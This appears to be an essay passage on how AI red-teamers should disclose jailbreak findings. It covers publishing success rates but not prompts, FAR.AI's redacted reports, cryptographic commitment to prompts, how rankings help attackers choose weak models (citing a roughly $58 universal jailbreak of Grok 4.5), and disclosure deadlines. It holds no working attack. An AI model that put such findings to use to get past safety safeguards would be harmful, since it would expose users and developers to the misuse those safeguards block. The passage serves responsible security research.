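Most of a good report is harmless to publish, because success rates, budgets, error rates and the names of broad attack types don't include a working prompt. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, so somebody independent can reproduce the results even though ordinary readers can't. A tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts straight away and the prompts themselves after a fix, which would prove that nobody had altered them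 in between.

Attackers can use even a results table that omits the prompts to choose which model to try. FAR.AI expects people refused by one model to move on to others, and a public ranking shortens their search. For the weakest products, though, it helps only a little. If finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs about $58, an attacker could discover its weakness without a ranking. Customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests themselves, so they probably gain more from publication than attackers do.

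Publishing a working prompt is much riskier. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a public technique the full score for discoverability, so releasing a jailbreak can raise its severity. Testers should normally tell the developer first, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute how serious a jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale could help with the disputes. To deal with delay and inaction, testers need a deadline after which they may publish at least the success rate. For open-weight models, waiting protects fewer people, because downloaded copies stay unfixed.
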